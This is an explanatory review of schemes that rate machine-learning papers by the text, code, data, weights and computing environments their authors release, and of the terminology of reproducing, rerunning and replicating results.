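# Taxonomies of Machine-Learning Reproducibility Based on Available Descriptions, Code and Data

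## What a machine-learning paper can release

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In most papers in the field, the authors propose a method, test it on some data and report a number for how well it did. A reader who wants to check that number, or to use the method on a new problem, has to know what the authors did and often needs the files they used. Some authors publish only the text of the paper, while others also release their code, their data, the trained model or even a copy of the software on their machine.

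Researchers have proposed several schemes that give a paper a level based on what its authors released. An early one is the spectrum that the biostatistician Roger Peng published in 2011. These availability-based schemes count artifacts, meaning anything that comes with a paper besides its text, but they differ in which artifacts they count.

### One experiment, from raw data to conclusion

Gundersen (2021), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, divides a machine-learning experiment into steps and lists what each step produces. The example experiment tests whether a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple adjustable units, can compete with people at sorting images into classes on standard tests.

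They began by gathering data from six benchmark datasets, which many groups use to compare methods. Researchers normally divide such data into a training set, from which the program learns, a validation set, which they use to choose between versions of the program, and a test set, which they keep aside until the end to estimate how well the program will do on new examples. If information from the test set reaches the program during training, the score will be too high, a fault known as data leakage. This step produces two artifacts, the dataset and a record of which example went into which part.

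Readers can usually get the dataset. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. They found that the share of empirical papers using at least one open dataset rose from 68% in 2014 to 91% in 2024, though the dataset could be one made by other researchers. A record of how the dataset was split is smaller and easier to leave out. Without it, another team has to spend time and computing power looking for a split that gives comparable results.

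The next step is preprocessing, which in Gundersen's example meant shifting, scaling, rotating and distorting the raw images before training. The artifacts are the preprocessing code and the altered images, which a paper may cover in one sentence. "The data" can therefore mean several different files. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) includes a copy of the checklist that authors fill in for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The checklist asks how a reader can get the raw, preprocessed, intermediate and generated data.

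A paper can release its method as a description and as code. Every paper that proposes a method outlines the algorithm's steps in words, equations or pseudocode, which a person can read but a computer cannot run. The code can be run, and it specifies many details that the description leaves open. Coakley and colleagues found open code for 13% of empirical papers in 2014 and 69% in 2024. But open code may not include everything needed to repeat the experiments. Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried to repeat a study of learning on robot arms that had released a software library and some examples, but not the scripts for the reported experiments. They asked the study's lead author for the scripts several times but did not get them, for legal reasons.

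Before training starts, researchers set the hyperparameters, which are the settings that the program does not learn for itself. Common examples are the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training set. A configuration file can hold them all. Lynnerup and colleagues count missing hyperparameters among the most common obstacles to repeating machine-learning research. They explain that authors forget to report a setting because it seemed unimportant or because they had left it at the software's default.

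The authors also choose a random seed, the number that starts the computer's generator of random numbers. Training uses random numbers for such things as the network's starting state, and the same seed gives the same sequence of them. This matters more than it may sound. Reimers and Gurevych demonstrated that the choice of seed can change the reported results of systems that label the words in a text, a finding that *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) cites in arguing that settings belong to the scientific record. A seed does not fix everything, though. Lynnerup and colleagues trained a real robot arm ten times with one seed. Seven runs agreed and the last three drifted away, whereas ten runs in a simulator stayed close together. They suspected physical causes such as late sensor readings. (They also admit that they had not set seeds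 in advance for their own main results.)

Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an image. With the weights, a reader can use the finished model without training it again. Researchers release weights less often than code or data. In *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) surveyed leading computer-vision and machine-learning conferences and found weights available for 746 of the 2,872 accepted papers in one set, about a quarter.

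Experiments run in a computing environment, which includes the operating system, the software libraries and their exact versions. Code that works in one environment may fail in another or produce different results. Tatman, VanderPlas and Dane (2018), in *A Practical Taxonomy of Reproducibility for Machine Learning Research*, call this the "it runs on my machine" problem. Authors often name their hardware and main libraries in the text, but far fewer release the complete environment, which is a separate artifact. *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (2026), itself a paper on reproducibility, gives "partial" as its answer to the conference checklist item on hardware, operating system and library versions.

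The trained network now predicts a class for each test image. A paper has no room for thousands of labels, so readers see them only if the authors post them as a file. The authors use the labels to compute a metric, here the error rate, which is the share of images the network got wrong. The paper always includes the resulting table, but often not the script that computed it. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, give a made-up example in which the script reveals a discrepancy that readers could not find from the table alone. The table lists the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a model's mistakes, as 0.80 for one model and 0.60 for another. The authors' script prints 0.64 and 0.36, the squares of those figures, which is what a missing square root would produce.

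Last, the authors interpret the results. In the image study, the network had lower error rates than people, and the authors concluded that such networks compete with humans on these benchmarks. The paper's text contains both the conclusion and the argument for it, so there is no further file to release.

### Why text alone came to seem insufficient

The argument for releasing the rest began in seismology, before the current wave of machine learning. Jon Claerbout's group, the Stanford Exploration Project, turned recordings of seismic waves into images of the ground below. Schwab, Karrenbach and Claerbout (2000) recall in *Making Scientific Computations Reproducible* that in the mid-1980s the laboratory's researchers usually could not redo their own computations a few months after finishing a project "without considerable agony".

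In *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning*, Claerbout and Karrenbach (1992) described a remedy in which the author attaches a button or name tag to each figure caption, so that the reader can recalculate the figure "from all its data, parameters, and programs". To test a document, someone runs one command to delete the figures and another to rebuild them, then checks whether the rebuilt figures match the originals. Claerbout and Karrenbach wrote that this no longer takes an expert and that "a clerk can do it". The group marked every figure as reproducible or not. In one progress report with 18 authors and 246 illustrations, somewhat more than half could be rebuilt. Most of the others were line drawings, and some came from a parallel computer or from other sites.

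*WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (Buckheit and Donoho, 1995) carried the idea into statistics. WaveLab was the group's free software library for wavelets, which are mathematical tools for breaking signals into parts, and it included the code behind the figures in the group's articles. Buckheit and Donoho justify the effort with stories from their own work. After an 18-hour day of adjusting figures, they had a few hundred printed sheets, and the next morning they could not tell which ones matched the settings in the article. In another story, a composite of two real incidents, an author kept the details of a published picture vague because nobody remembered the parameters that had produced it.

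In one story, a student keeps telling a professor that an idea does not work. The idea may be wrong, but the student may also have programmed it incorrectly, run a correct program with the wrong parameters, or plotted the wrong aspect of the result. The professor cannot tell which by talking to the student, and has to examine the student's computing environment to find out. A reader who has only the published paper faces the same problem, with less chance to ask questions.

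Later authors often quote Buckheit and Donoho's line that an article about computational science is "not the scholarship itself, it is merely advertising of the scholarship". In their view, the scholarship is "the complete software development environment", together with the full instructions for producing the figures. They presented the slogan as a summary of Claerbout's thinking, and the comparison to advertising does appear in the Stanford group's own material. The notice for *Seismology on CD-ROM*, a Stanford Exploration Project disc, includes a complaint about authors who "merely wish to advertise their scholarship without really sharing it". Tatman and colleagues give a later version of the slogan that includes the words "code and data". The original mentions neither by name, although Claerbout's definition of a reproducible figure did include the data.

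Early advocates of reproducible computational research disagreed about how much work it takes. Claerbout and Karrenbach thought it required little more than filing things systematically. Buckheit and Donoho replied that this "grossly understates" the work, and held that nobody could ever require researchers to publish their code. Three decades later, the NeurIPS checklist still allows researchers to answer "no" when asked whether they release code and data, and reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution.

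### Reproducibility, replicability, repeatability

The early writers also gave the field a vocabulary, which it later reversed. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) describes the Claerbout convention, in which reproducing a result means running the same software on the same input and getting the same output, while replicating it means writing new software from the published description and getting a similar enough result. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the reversal to a 2009 workshop paper by Chris Drummond, who used "replicability" for what others called reproducibility and gave little reason except that he found this usage reasonable. Plesser views Drummond's usage more favorably because it fits the experimental sciences better. In analytical chemistry, repeatability concerns one person titrating several times in a row with the same glassware,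 and reproducibility concerns different people in different laboratories.

In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, took the definitions for its paper badges from the science of measurement, and its usage matched Drummond's. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM then swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" on the advice of a standards body, to match usage in other sciences. ACM did not alter the papers it had already badged, so "Results Replicated" on a 2019 paper means that other people obtained the results using the authors' artifacts, while on a 2021 paper it means that they did so without them.

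| What happens | Claerbout convention | ACM until 14 May 2020 | ACM from 15 May 2020 | Word used below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors run their own experiment again | no term | repeatability | repeatability | repeat by the authors |
| Other people run the authors' code on the authors' data | reproducibility | replicability | reproducibility | rerun |
| Other people write new code from the paper's description | replicability | reproducibility | replicability | reimplementation |

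Even the Claerbout column makes usage look more consistent than it is in the literature. Barba, who also draws on Peng's work in epidemiology, defines replication by the collection of new data, so new code alone would not qualify. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field and recommends Claerbout's sense of "reproducibility", but many authors use the word for all of these concepts without distinguishing them.

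Below, a *reproduction* is any attempt by other people to obtain a paper's result again. It is a *rerun* if they use the authors' code and data, and a *reimplementation* if they write their own code from the description.

### Three questions under one word

Even when the vocabulary is settled, "reproducibility" can mean either that a paper's materials are available or that someone has obtained its result again. Tatman and colleagues rate a paper's reproducibility as low, medium or high according to which files the authors supplied, so a paper can be rated high before anyone has tried to run its code.

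Dong and colleagues used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures from 36 conference papers whose authors had submitted their materials. In the first round, 85 checks did not succeed. For 68 of those, the agent identified nothing to request from the authors, since a failed check can reflect private data or an experiment too long for the conference to run. A successful check can also mislead, because a script may rebuild a table perfectly from numbers that the authors saved earlier, without repeating the experiment.

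It also takes some care to say when a result has come back. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, who use "reproduction" only for reruns, write the score that a new team measures as

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the average score that faithful runs of the experiment would give, $D$ is the shift that arises when the team departs from the specified experiment, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation from run to run. The published score is itself one observation and may lie some way from $\mu$. An honest rerun can therefore miss it slightly, and a team that did something different can land on it by luck. More runs will average out $\varepsilon$ but leave $D$ where it was.

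A third question is soundness, or whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Claerbout and Karrenbach's clerk could confirm that a figure had been reproduced but could not tell whether it showed what the researchers thought it did. If test data leaked into training, rerunning the code faithfully will produce the same inflated score. The problem can also arise without any error in the code, as with the image classifier. Gundersen notes that other researchers have obtained such low error rates many times but still dispute the claim that deep learning outperforms people.

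## Scales that run from paper only to a full computing environment

The simplest availability-based schemes rank papers on a single scale. Papers published as text only rank lowest, and papers rank higher as their authors add code, data and some means of running them. Peng (2011), in *Reproducible Research in Computational Science*, presented one of these scales for scientists who want to check a claim. Tatman and colleagues adapted it in 2018 for practitioners who want to use a method. In 2021, six life-science researchers proposed bronze, silver and gold standards for people who have to decide whether to trust a model. Because the scales have different purposes, a paper with the same files can reach the middle of one without qualifying for any level of another.

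### Peng's spectrum

Peng was concerned with studies that are impractical to repeat in full. Scientists normally test a claim by replication, which Peng defines as independent investigators collecting their own data and checking whether the claim holds up. Replicating a study of how pollutants affect health might require following a large group of people for years, but regulators have to decide sooner. For such cases, Peng proposed a minimum standard under which authors release their data and code so that others can at least rerun the analysis.

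Between no replication and full replication, Peng drew a line with five positions:

1. publication only, at the end marked "not reproducible"
2. publication and code
3. publication, code and data
4. publication with linked and executable code and data
5. full replication, at the end marked "gold standard"

A reader can place a paper in one of the first four positions by looking at what its authors released. The fifth, full replication, requires another team, which could carry it out even for a paper released without any files. Full replication is therefore the goal, the other levels are proxies for it, and the two later scales leave it out.

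A dispute over a system for reading mammograms shows how little a paper alone can offer someone trying to reproduce the work. McKinney and colleagues, who built the system, wrote that their supplementary methods had enough detail to "support replication with non-proprietary libraries". *The importance of transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence research* replied that the description left out several hyperparameters for the system's three networks, and that rebuilding a complex program from text alone is subjective and difficult even when the description is long.

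Peng thought code was worth making available even without the data, and even if it was not clean or beautiful, since readers could check it for mistakes and borrow ideas from it. But often there was no code to release, because researchers had explored their data in interactive software that did not record what they clicked, or had used several programs without saving the code that combined the results.

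The third position leaves open which data the authors have to share. *Reproducible Research* (2020), a retrospective on the movement, describes an "analytic dataset" that generally contains all the data directly linked to a published number. Authors can release that dataset and withhold the raw measurements they derived it from. A reader could then recompute the published figures but could not check how the authors had cleaned the data. The retrospective concludes that a universal cut-off for what authors must share is hard to set, and that research communities have developed their own standards.

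Peng's article never defines "linked and executable". The phrase fits Claerbout's figures, which have recalculation buttons. Tatman and colleagues take the phrase to mean that the authors also supply the computing environment, although Peng does not discuss library versions or operating systems.

Peng was also an editor at *Biostatistics*, which printed a D on the first page of an article if its authors had released their data and a C if they had released their code. An article received an R only after an editor had run the code on the data and obtained the published results. Between July 2009 and July 2011, 21 of 125 articles received at least one letter, and five received an R. Unlike these letters, Peng's spectrum does not distinguish between releasing data and code and having someone rerun them successfully.

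### Low, medium and high

Tatman and colleagues wrote for someone who has read about a new method and wants to apply it to their own problem. This reader often starts by reproducing the published result. If the numbers match, the code is probably working, and the reader can swap in new data. The original study then serves the same purpose as a software library's sample code.

Tatman and colleagues rate a paper's reproducibility as low if only the text is available, medium if the code and data are also available, and high if the computing environment is provided as well. They illustrate each level with a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

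Tatman and colleagues' example of low reproducibility is a 2007 paper by Sylvain Gelly and David Silver on a search method used in programs that play Go. The paper had no code or data, yet ICML gave it a "Test of Time" award ten years later. They do not blame Gelly and Silver, since GitHub, now the usual place to share code, did not exist until the following year. The award shows that a paper's reproducibility level does not measure its influence.

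For the medium level, Tatman and colleagues chose *Lost Relatives of the Gumbel Trick* (2017), a paper about sampling from a probability distribution by adding random noise. They judged the code and data shared on GitHub sufficient to reproduce the paper's findings and figures.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) is an example from the high end of the scale. Koh and Liang traced a model's predictions back to the training examples most responsible for them. They supplied the computing environment both through a website where readers could run the code in a browser and through Docker, which packages software with the libraries it needs.

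Tatman and colleagues, unlike Peng, have no level for code alone, which they say does not make sense for machine learning. They do not explain why, but without the original data, a practitioner has no known answer to check the code against. They apply the same rule to reinforcement learning, in which a program produces its own data as it learns by trial and error, so authors should save and share those data too.

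The line between medium and high is not entirely clear. Tatman and colleagues advise authors at the medium level to list every library and its version, for instance in a lockfile, which lets a computer install exactly those versions. They present this as an improvement within the medium level, so a paper with a lockfile apparently stays there. To reach the high level, authors must provide an environment in which the code already runs.

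Lynnerup and colleagues like the simplicity of this scale but object to its use of "reproducibility". In the Claerbout convention, someone who has only the paper can replicate a result but cannot reproduce it. Tatman and colleagues' "low reproducibility" is therefore replicability, and only their medium and high levels concern reproducibility.

The objection is sound as a point about terminology. Tatman and colleagues say they follow Claerbout and Karrenbach, but they use "replication" for applying a technique to a new dataset, which is different from writing new code. Their label also suggests that readers of low and medium papers do the same job with different amounts of help, when readers of low papers have to reimplement the method and readers of medium papers can rerun it. Peng avoided the problem by putting papers published without code or data at the "not reproducible" end of his scale.

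The ranking still holds despite this objection, because a practitioner who wants a working program that produces the published number will usually get one sooner with the code than without it, whatever the activity is called. Lynnerup and colleagues also apply their own terms inconsistently to the medium level. In the body of their paper, they call work done without the authors' environment replication, but in the appendix they match the medium level, which has no environment, with reproducibility.

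### Three ways to share an environment

Tatman and colleagues describe hosted services, containers and virtual machines, ordered by how long each takes a paper's authors to prepare. All three can save readers from installing libraries one by one, but they fail in different ways.

A hosted service runs the code on a company's or university's computers, so the reader needs only a browser. In 2018, free services limited how long a program could run (six hours on Kaggle, twelve on Google Colab), which made them unsuitable for experiments that needed days of training.

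The host also controls the software. Google often updates the many libraries that come installed in Colab. In *Google Colab Adds More Back to School Improvements!*, Shumway and Cuff (2025) acknowledged that people who reran a notebook after a few months could hit "a wall of dependency or compatibility errors". Google responded by letting users lock a notebook to an earlier version of the Colab environment, but according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each version remains available for only a year after its release. Authors can add code to a notebook to install particular library versions, though this does not work for core components such as Python itself. On Google's service for businesses, Python 3.10, a widely used version, will stop being available on August 17, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Runtimes and runtime templates*.

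Sometimes the whole hosting service closes. Microsoft's *How can I access my projects on Azure Notebooks* records that the site retired on January 15, 2021, less than three years after Tatman and colleagues listed it as a host. The team behind GenePattern, a free platform for genomic analysis, gave 40 days' notice in *GenePattern Server Shutting Down June 15, 2026*. The notice also covered the platform's notebooks and warned users to download their data before the team deleted everything.

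Containers depend less on a single company, because readers can run them on their own machines. A container packages the code, data and libraries together. It uses the core of the host machine's operating system, so a container built on Linux will not run directly on Windows.

Docker users can share an environment as a Dockerfile or as an image. A Dockerfile is a text file that lists the steps for building the environment, such as which base system to start from and which packages to install. An image is a snapshot of all the files in the built environment. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) reviewed what researchers had written about Docker and found that some treated the two as interchangeable, claiming that either one guarantees the same environment.

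A Dockerfile and an image built from it are not interchangeable, because many Dockerfiles contain instructions whose effect changes over time. If a line installs a numerical library without naming a version, a build in 2023 will fetch the version then current, and a build in 2025 from the same Dockerfile will fetch a newer one. In the changed environment, the experiment may crash or give a different result.

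To find out how often this happens, Malka and colleagues collected 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. When they reran the builds less than two years later, 3,836 (72%) still worked. They could compare the packages in 1,096 of the new images with those in the originals. Only 70 had exactly the same packages in the same versions. When they ignored version numbers, 573 matched, just over half.

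Sharing the image avoids this problem because nobody has to build it, but someone has to keep storing a large file. Malka and colleagues identified the original online locations of 3,620 images, and only 1,541 of the images were still there. The builds came from software projects in general, and a research group that archives its image carefully should do better. Even so, the results are evidence against treating a Dockerfile on GitHub as a permanent record.

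Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, applied a stricter test to 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile. Only 1,123 produced an image, although the failures included repositories that had become inaccessible and builds that ran out of time. Solarin then built each working image twice and checked whether the two copies were bit-for-bit identical. Only 30 pairs matched at first, and setting fixed timestamps made another 209 match. This test helps detect tampering, Solarin's main concern, but it is stricter than a scientist needs. Two images can fail it because their installation logs differ, which does not normally change a model's score. The package versions that Malka and colleagues compared are more relevant to a rerun.

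Malka and colleagues tested whether common recommendations for writing Dockerfiles, such as naming an exact version for every package, prevent this decay. They found only weak effects, which together explained about 5% of the variation in whether an old Dockerfile still worked. Dockerfiles for Docker's official images did better, but 15 of 121 no longer built. Malka and colleagues suggest that people who need more certainty consider package managers such as Nix and Guix, which were designed to rebuild the same environment each time.

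Unlike a container, a virtual machine includes the entire operating system, so readers can run a Linux machine inside a Windows one. Tatman and colleagues note that virtual machines are generally orders of magnitude larger than containers and can take much longer to start. Their size makes the storage problem worse. Neither a container nor a virtual machine includes the hardware, and programs that train models on graphics chips can give slightly different results with another chip or driver.

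A written record is the easiest safeguard and does not depend on a host. In *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, a single comment documenting the environment made a small, unreliable Python simulation "re-runnable". Such a comment would not place a paper at the high level, but it may still be readable after the hosted notebook is gone.

### Bronze, silver and gold

The life-science standards rest on the idea that reproducibility depends on how much time a reader must spend working to reproduce a paper. The scale runs from a paper that nobody could ever reproduce to one that a reader can reproduce with a single keystroke, even if the computer then needs a week to train the model.

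Bronze requires authors to publish their data, code and the trained weights of the models behind their results. The data must include the raw form, a point Peng left open. The code must cover every stage, from processing the data and training the model to drawing the figures. Authors must also put the weights and code in an archive such as Zenodo, which is designed to keep files permanently. A GitHub page alone is not enough, because its owner can delete it.

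Silver adds three requirements. One command must install all the software the code depends on. The authors must document the operating system and hardware they used, the running time, and the order in which to run the scripts. They must also remove randomness from the analysis, mainly by fixing the random seeds. A container can meet the first requirement, but the proposers worried that it could hide fragile code that works in only one exact environment. They recommended that authors who use containers also check that the code runs on an up-to-date operating system.

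To reach gold, authors have to automate everything, so that one command downloads the data, trains the model and produces the tables and figures. Claerbout's group used a similar test for its figures.

These standards are for readers who want to examine a model as well as rerun an experiment. A hospital researcher might want to know whether a model performs worse for some groups of patients, or whether it relies on an accidental feature of the images. The proposers put the weights and raw data at the lowest level so that other people can look for biases the original authors don't know about and so can't report.

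### One paper on three scales

A team might train a network to recognize diseased cells in microscope images, then release only its raw images and all its code on GitHub. The release would not include the weights or a file listing the library versions.

| | Peng's spectrum | Low, medium and high | Bronze, silver and gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Publication only; code; code and data; linked and executable code and data | Low: paper only; medium: code and data; high: code, data and environment | Bronze: data, code and weights; silver: easy installation, documentation, no randomness; gold: one command |
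| Intended reader | Scientist checking a claim | Practitioner applying a method | Life scientist deciding whether to trust a model |
| Are weights required? | No | No | Yes, from bronze upward |
| Place of the imagined paper | Code and data | Medium | Below bronze |
| What it needs to move up | A way to link and execute the code and data | A hosted notebook, container or virtual machine | Weights and a permanent archive |
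| Code without data | Second position | No level of its own | Below bronze |

The imagined paper ranks in the middle of two scales and does not qualify for the third. Its most obvious practical fault is that it omits library versions, but that is not why it fails to qualify, since the third scale does not require authors to address versions until the silver level. A reader might spend days guessing which versions the team used. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* cites a study in which less than half of the code ran, even after the researchers contacted the original authors.

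The scales can also rank the same two papers in opposite orders. Suppose one paper comes with a working container, code and data but no weights, while another comes with archived code, raw data and weights, plus a lockfile, full instructions and fixed seeds. On Tatman and colleagues' scale, the first paper is high and the second is medium. On the life-science scale, the first is below bronze and the second is silver. A single scale cannot represent every reader's preference, because someone who wants to run the experiment right away would probably choose the first paper, while someone who wants to test the trained model for bias would choose the second.

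The three groups disagree most clearly about code released without data. The life-science proposers considered it nearly useless without either data or weights, because it would have nothing to run on. Peng's view seems fairer, since a reader who cannot run a script can still read it and could notice a missing square root in the line that computes an error. None of the three scales has a separate level for data without code, and representing it requires a scheme with separate types.

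Of these scales, only the bronze standard deals well with partly available code, because it lists what the code must cover. The robot study that Lynnerup and colleagues tried to repeat was missing its experiment scripts. For two of the four learning algorithms, the original researchers also withheld changes they had made to other people's code to record the results, and Lynnerup and colleagues left those two out. Because some of the study's code was on GitHub, a hurried assessor could have placed it a level too high.

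Authors who use private data may be unable to move up the scale even if they want to. Tatman and colleagues allow authors to anonymize data where necessary. The life-science standards are more detailed and let authors put sensitive data in a repository that checks who is asking for access. The proposers wanted journals to approve each such case, so that controlled access would not become another version of "data available on request". If authors cannot share the data at all, they should at least share the model's weights, provided they trained the model in a way that prevents readers from extracting patients' records. Readers could then try the model on other data, though they could not fully reproduce the study.

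A paper's level can also drop when its authors change nothing. If a team had shared its only working environment through Azure Notebooks in 2018, its paper would have been rated high until January 2021 and no better than medium afterward. Even a gold paper can lose its level, because the single command may have to download a library that no longer exists. Tatman and colleagues cite a study of language-processing papers in which roughly 20% of links had broken or gone out of date within five years. They recommend keeping copies on several platforms that do not depend on the author's university. An assessor could also record when the environment last worked, but none of the three scales includes such a date.

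## Types defined by which of text, code and data are shared

Odd Erik Gundersen developed two schemes with a category for papers that share data but not code, one with Sigbjørn Kjensmo in 2018 and one alone in 2021. Both use the labels R1, R2 and R3, but the 2021 numbering runs in roughly the opposite order, and researchers have used both schemes.

### The 2018 degrees

*State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018) first distinguishes an AI method from an AI program. The method is an idea, such as a way of training a network to recognize digits, and the program is one piece of code that carries it out. Researchers usually want to make a claim about the method, but they can only test a program on particular data. If a good score came from a quirk in the program, they learn little about the method.

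Their three degrees therefore depend on what another team keeps and what it changes when it repeats the experiment:

- **R1, experiment reproducible:** the same implementation gives the same results on the same data.
- **R2, data reproducible:** a new implementation gives the same results on the same data.
- **R3, method reproducible:** a new implementation gives the same results on different data.

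The standard for "the same results" loosens from R1 to R3. At R1, Gundersen and Kjensmo expect exactly the published numbers, and if the libraries are also the same, they attribute any difference to the hardware. At R2, they accept small differences, since two programs can round numbers differently. At R3, the numbers will differ because the data do. The results only have to support the same hypothesis, but Gundersen and Kjensmo want a strict statistical test to back that up.

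They put the degrees in two orders, which run in opposite directions:

$$R1 < R2 < R3 \quad \text{(generality)}$$

$$\text{doc}(R3) \subset \text{doc}(R2) \subset \text{doc}(R1) \quad \text{(documentation required)}$$

Here doc(R1) is the set of documentation that another team needs for an R1 repeat, and ⊂ means "is contained in". An R3 repeat needs only a description of the method, an R2 repeat also needs the data, and an R1 repeat needs both of these plus the code and settings of the experiment. An R1 success shows that one program works on one dataset. An R2 success makes it unlikely that the result came from a quirk of the original code, and an R3 success does the same for the original data. R3 repeats therefore support the broadest conclusion and need the least documentation from the original team, but they require the most work from the second team.

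Gundersen and Kjensmo offered their degrees of reproducibility partly as a correction to Peng, and also turned them into scores for a survey of 400 papers. They objected that Peng's spectrum neglects results that other people obtain with different data or a different implementation. The objection is only partly fair, because Peng's last position, full replication, does involve new data. The spectrum does lack a position for new code on the old data.

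The 2018 degrees leave out running the original code on new data. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that tell people how to change an automated decision about them, uses a grid with all four combinations of original or different code and data. It calls original code on different data "replicable". This category covers Tatman and colleagues' example of a practitioner who downloads a program to try it on a new problem.

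The required contents of a method description also changed. The 2018 paper counted hyperparameters and other settings as part of the experiment, so in principle authors could meet the documentation requirement for R3 without reporting them. *Standing on the Feet of Giants* (Gundersen, 2019) moved the settings into the method group, along with the hypothesis and prediction, because a team that has only the text needs it to describe the experiment.

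### The 2021 types and the degrees of agreement

A rerun can give a result far from the exact match that R1 required in 2018. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one model gave test accuracies ranging from 9% to 99%. The 2018 degrees combined how closely a new result matches the old one with what the second team had to work with, so it helps to record the two separately.

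Gundersen separated them in 2021. He also changed the definition of reproducibility. In 2018 another team had to produce the same results using the same method, while in 2021 it had to draw the same conclusions by following the documentation that the original team shared. For the documentation, he defined four types:

| 2021 type | Text | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Description | yes | no | no |
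| R2 Code | yes | yes | no |
| R3 Data | yes | no | yes |
| R4 Experiment | yes | yes | yes |

He defined three degrees of match, which correspond to the last steps of an experiment. The outcome is the program's raw output, such as a label for each test image. The analysis is what researchers compute from the outcome, such as an error rate. The interpretation is the conclusion they draw from the analysis.

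- A result is **outcome reproducible** if the new experiment produces the same outcome as the original.
- It is **analysis reproducible** if the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion.
- It is **interpretation reproducible** if a different analysis, of the same or a different outcome, still leads to the same conclusion.

A combined label has a letter for the degree and a number for the type. OR4 means that a team with the text, code and data obtained the same outcome, and IR1 means that a team with only the text reached the same conclusion through its own analysis.

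Later papers have kept the three degrees with small changes. *PRIMAD-LID* (2026), a framework for computational reproducibility, groups the outcome with the data, because the outcome is a file, and groups analysis and interpretation under consistency. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues accept an outcome that is "adequately similar" to the original. This standard is more forgiving, but it blurs the line between outcome and analysis, because someone has to decide how many labels may differ.

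### One digit classifier, two labels

Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues illustrate the labels with a 1998 study by Yann LeCun and others that used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their example hypothesis is that a convolutional network, which scans an image for small patterns such as strokes, recognizes digits better than a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. LeCun's group published the paper and the digits but no code, so the study is R3 in the 2021 numbering. We have to imagine that the group had released more to get OR4, and less to get IR1.

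For OR4, suppose the group had released the paper, the digits, the code and a file with the label that each network gave to each test image. A second team runs the code on a different computer with different library versions, and both networks give every image the same label as before. The error rates are therefore the same, and the convolutional network again performs better.

The file of labels is essential because two networks can each get 80 images wrong without getting the same 80 wrong, so identical error rates would not prove identical outcomes. Gundersen and Kjensmo found that only 4% of the papers they surveyed shared such output. LeCun's group did not, so nobody can show that the real study is outcome reproducible, however faithfully they repeat it. The different computer also matters. Gundersen argues that having someone else run the same program on the same hardware has little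 if any value, because it changes only who "pushes a button".

For IR1, suppose the group had released only the paper. The second team asks some volunteers to write digits, scans them, centers each one in its image, writes code for both networks and trains them. The images are new, so there are no original labels to compare. The team also computes the F1 score instead of the error rate used in the original. For the digit 7, for example, the F1 score combines the fraction of images labeled "7" that are sevens with the fraction of sevens that the network found. The convolutional network scores significantly higher, so the conclusion is the same. If the team had used the error rate, the reproduction would have been classified as AR1.

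The OR4 result makes it very unlikely that the authors invented or mistyped their table, and it shows that the result did not depend on one machine. It does not protect against a mistake in the code, such as one that causes data leakage. The IR1 result does, and it also shows that the conclusion holds for other people's handwriting. However, a failed IR1 attempt is hard to interpret. If the dense network had won, the team could not have told whether the cause was the new handwriting, the centering, a programming error or a false claim in the paper.

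Combining the three degrees with the four types gives twelve labels, but two of them, OR1 and OR2, are usually unattainable. Gundersen points out in his later essay, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, that nobody can match an outcome without the exact same data. A team can therefore achieve OR1 or OR2 only if it can get the data elsewhere or the code generates them, as a simulator does.

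In the same essay, Gundersen ranks the degrees by generality, with interpretation (which he renames "inferential") highest, then analysis, then outcome. Ranking interpretation highest is doubtful. By his definition, a team could rerun the original code, get identical labels, replace the error rate with the F1 score and count the result as interpretation reproducible, without testing the networks on a single new digit. Because the team chooses its own metric, it could also keep trying metrics until one agrees with the paper. The letter I indicates how loosely the results matched, but readers need to check whether the team used new code or new data to know how much new evidence it gathered.

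### The reversed numbering

The two schemes line up as follows, if the second team uses everything the authors shared:

| What the second team works from | 2018 degree | 2021 type |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | R3 | R1 |
| Text and code | none | R2 |
| Text and data | R2 | R3 |
| Text, code and data | R1 | R4 |

None of the numbers means the same thing in 2021 as it did in 2018. "R3" meant a paper with text only in 2018 and a paper with text and data in 2021, while "R1" changed from the type with the most documentation to the type with the least.

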